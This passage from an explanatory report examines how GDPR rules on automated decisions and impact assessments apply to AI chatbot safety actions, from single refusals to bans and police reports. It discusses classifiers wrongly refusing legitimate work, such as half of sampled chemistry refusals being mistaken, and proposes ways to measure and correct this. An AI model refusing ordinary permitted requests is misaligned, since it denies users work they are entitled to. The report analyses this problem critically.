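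OpenAI also says ChatGPT will answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. Such a rule is more likely to involve a decision about a person, because it depends on that person's history. But it could be fairer to the historian, who would lose nothing if her other conversations were harmless. The option with less legal risk is therefore not always better for users.

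A provider can limit the damage from refusals without reviewing each one. It could tell users clearly when it has withheld something, let them report mistakes, and have staff check a sample of those reports in each subject. If half of the sampled chemistry refusals were wrong, the provider should adjust the classifier, even though no individual chemist had a right to a review. It could also offer verified professionals less restrictive filters. But verification costs money, requires more personal data, and may exclude researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

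### The safety actions compared

The table combines these choices with the legal analysis of each action. The statuses are estimates for an ordinary adult user in the EU, and a particular user's circumstances can change them. Some of the suggested notices and reviews go further than the law requires.

| Safety action | Likely status under Article 22 | Notice | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal or blocked reply | Outside | Show that the assistant withheld something | A way to report mistakes, with staff checking a sample |
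| Rerouting | Usually outside | Name the model on the reply | A person, if it follows the account for weeks |
| Throttling | Usually outside if brief | The limit, its general cause and its end | A person, if it interrupts paid work |
| Automatically ended chat | Usually outside, but less clear for someone in distress | A supportive message, with sources of help | Staff check a sample, and every case that could lead to a pause |
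| Account flag that tightens filters | Possibly inside | The rule, the conversations and the end date | A person on request, and before any long extension |
| Treating an adult as a minor | Possibly inside | The change and how to correct it | A person, for anyone who cannot use the normal age check |
| Temporary hold | Possibly inside, though its necessity is easier to show | Immediately, with the reason and a deadline | A person, within about two days |
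| Automatic permanent ban | Usually inside for a paid or professional account | The reasons, and the fact that no person decided | A person on request |
| Ban after meaningful human review | Outside | The reasons | An appeal to a different person |
| Report to the police | Inside if automatic, outside if a person genuinely decides | As soon as the law and the investigation allow | A person before every report |

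### Assessing the system before using it

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to carry out an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. One example is systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The example does not contain the word "solely", so having staff make the final decision on every ban does not exempt a provider from the assessment.

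The assessment must describe the processing, consider whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and explain how the company will reduce them. The ICO advises services to map their safety workflows, find where decisions occur and work out which are solely automated. A provider could then use its own error rates to calculate how many people each step would affect, as in the invented example. It should do this separately for different subjects and languages, because the average error rate could be low even if the rate for chemists were 26%.

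The assessment should also cover what happens when the system does not work as planned. The provider could estimate how long holds would last if the number of flags doubled, and decide in advance when to switch a classifier off. A reasonable rule would be to stop automatic holds on a subject if reviewers reversed more than a third of them.

A careful assessment can take weeks, which is a problem if attackers have just found a new way round the safeguards. The GDPR lets one assessment cover a set of similar operations, so a provider can assess its general approach in advance and update the assessment when it adds a classifier. If the provider cannot reduce a remaining high risk, it has to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data, which can take eight weeks or more.

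The provider also has to update the assessment when the risks change. In her letter, O'Leary committed OpenAI to periodically reassessing the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence. A lower threshold would catch more dangerous users but also flag more harmless ones, so each reassessment should estimate both numbers and compare the previous estimates with what reviewers found.
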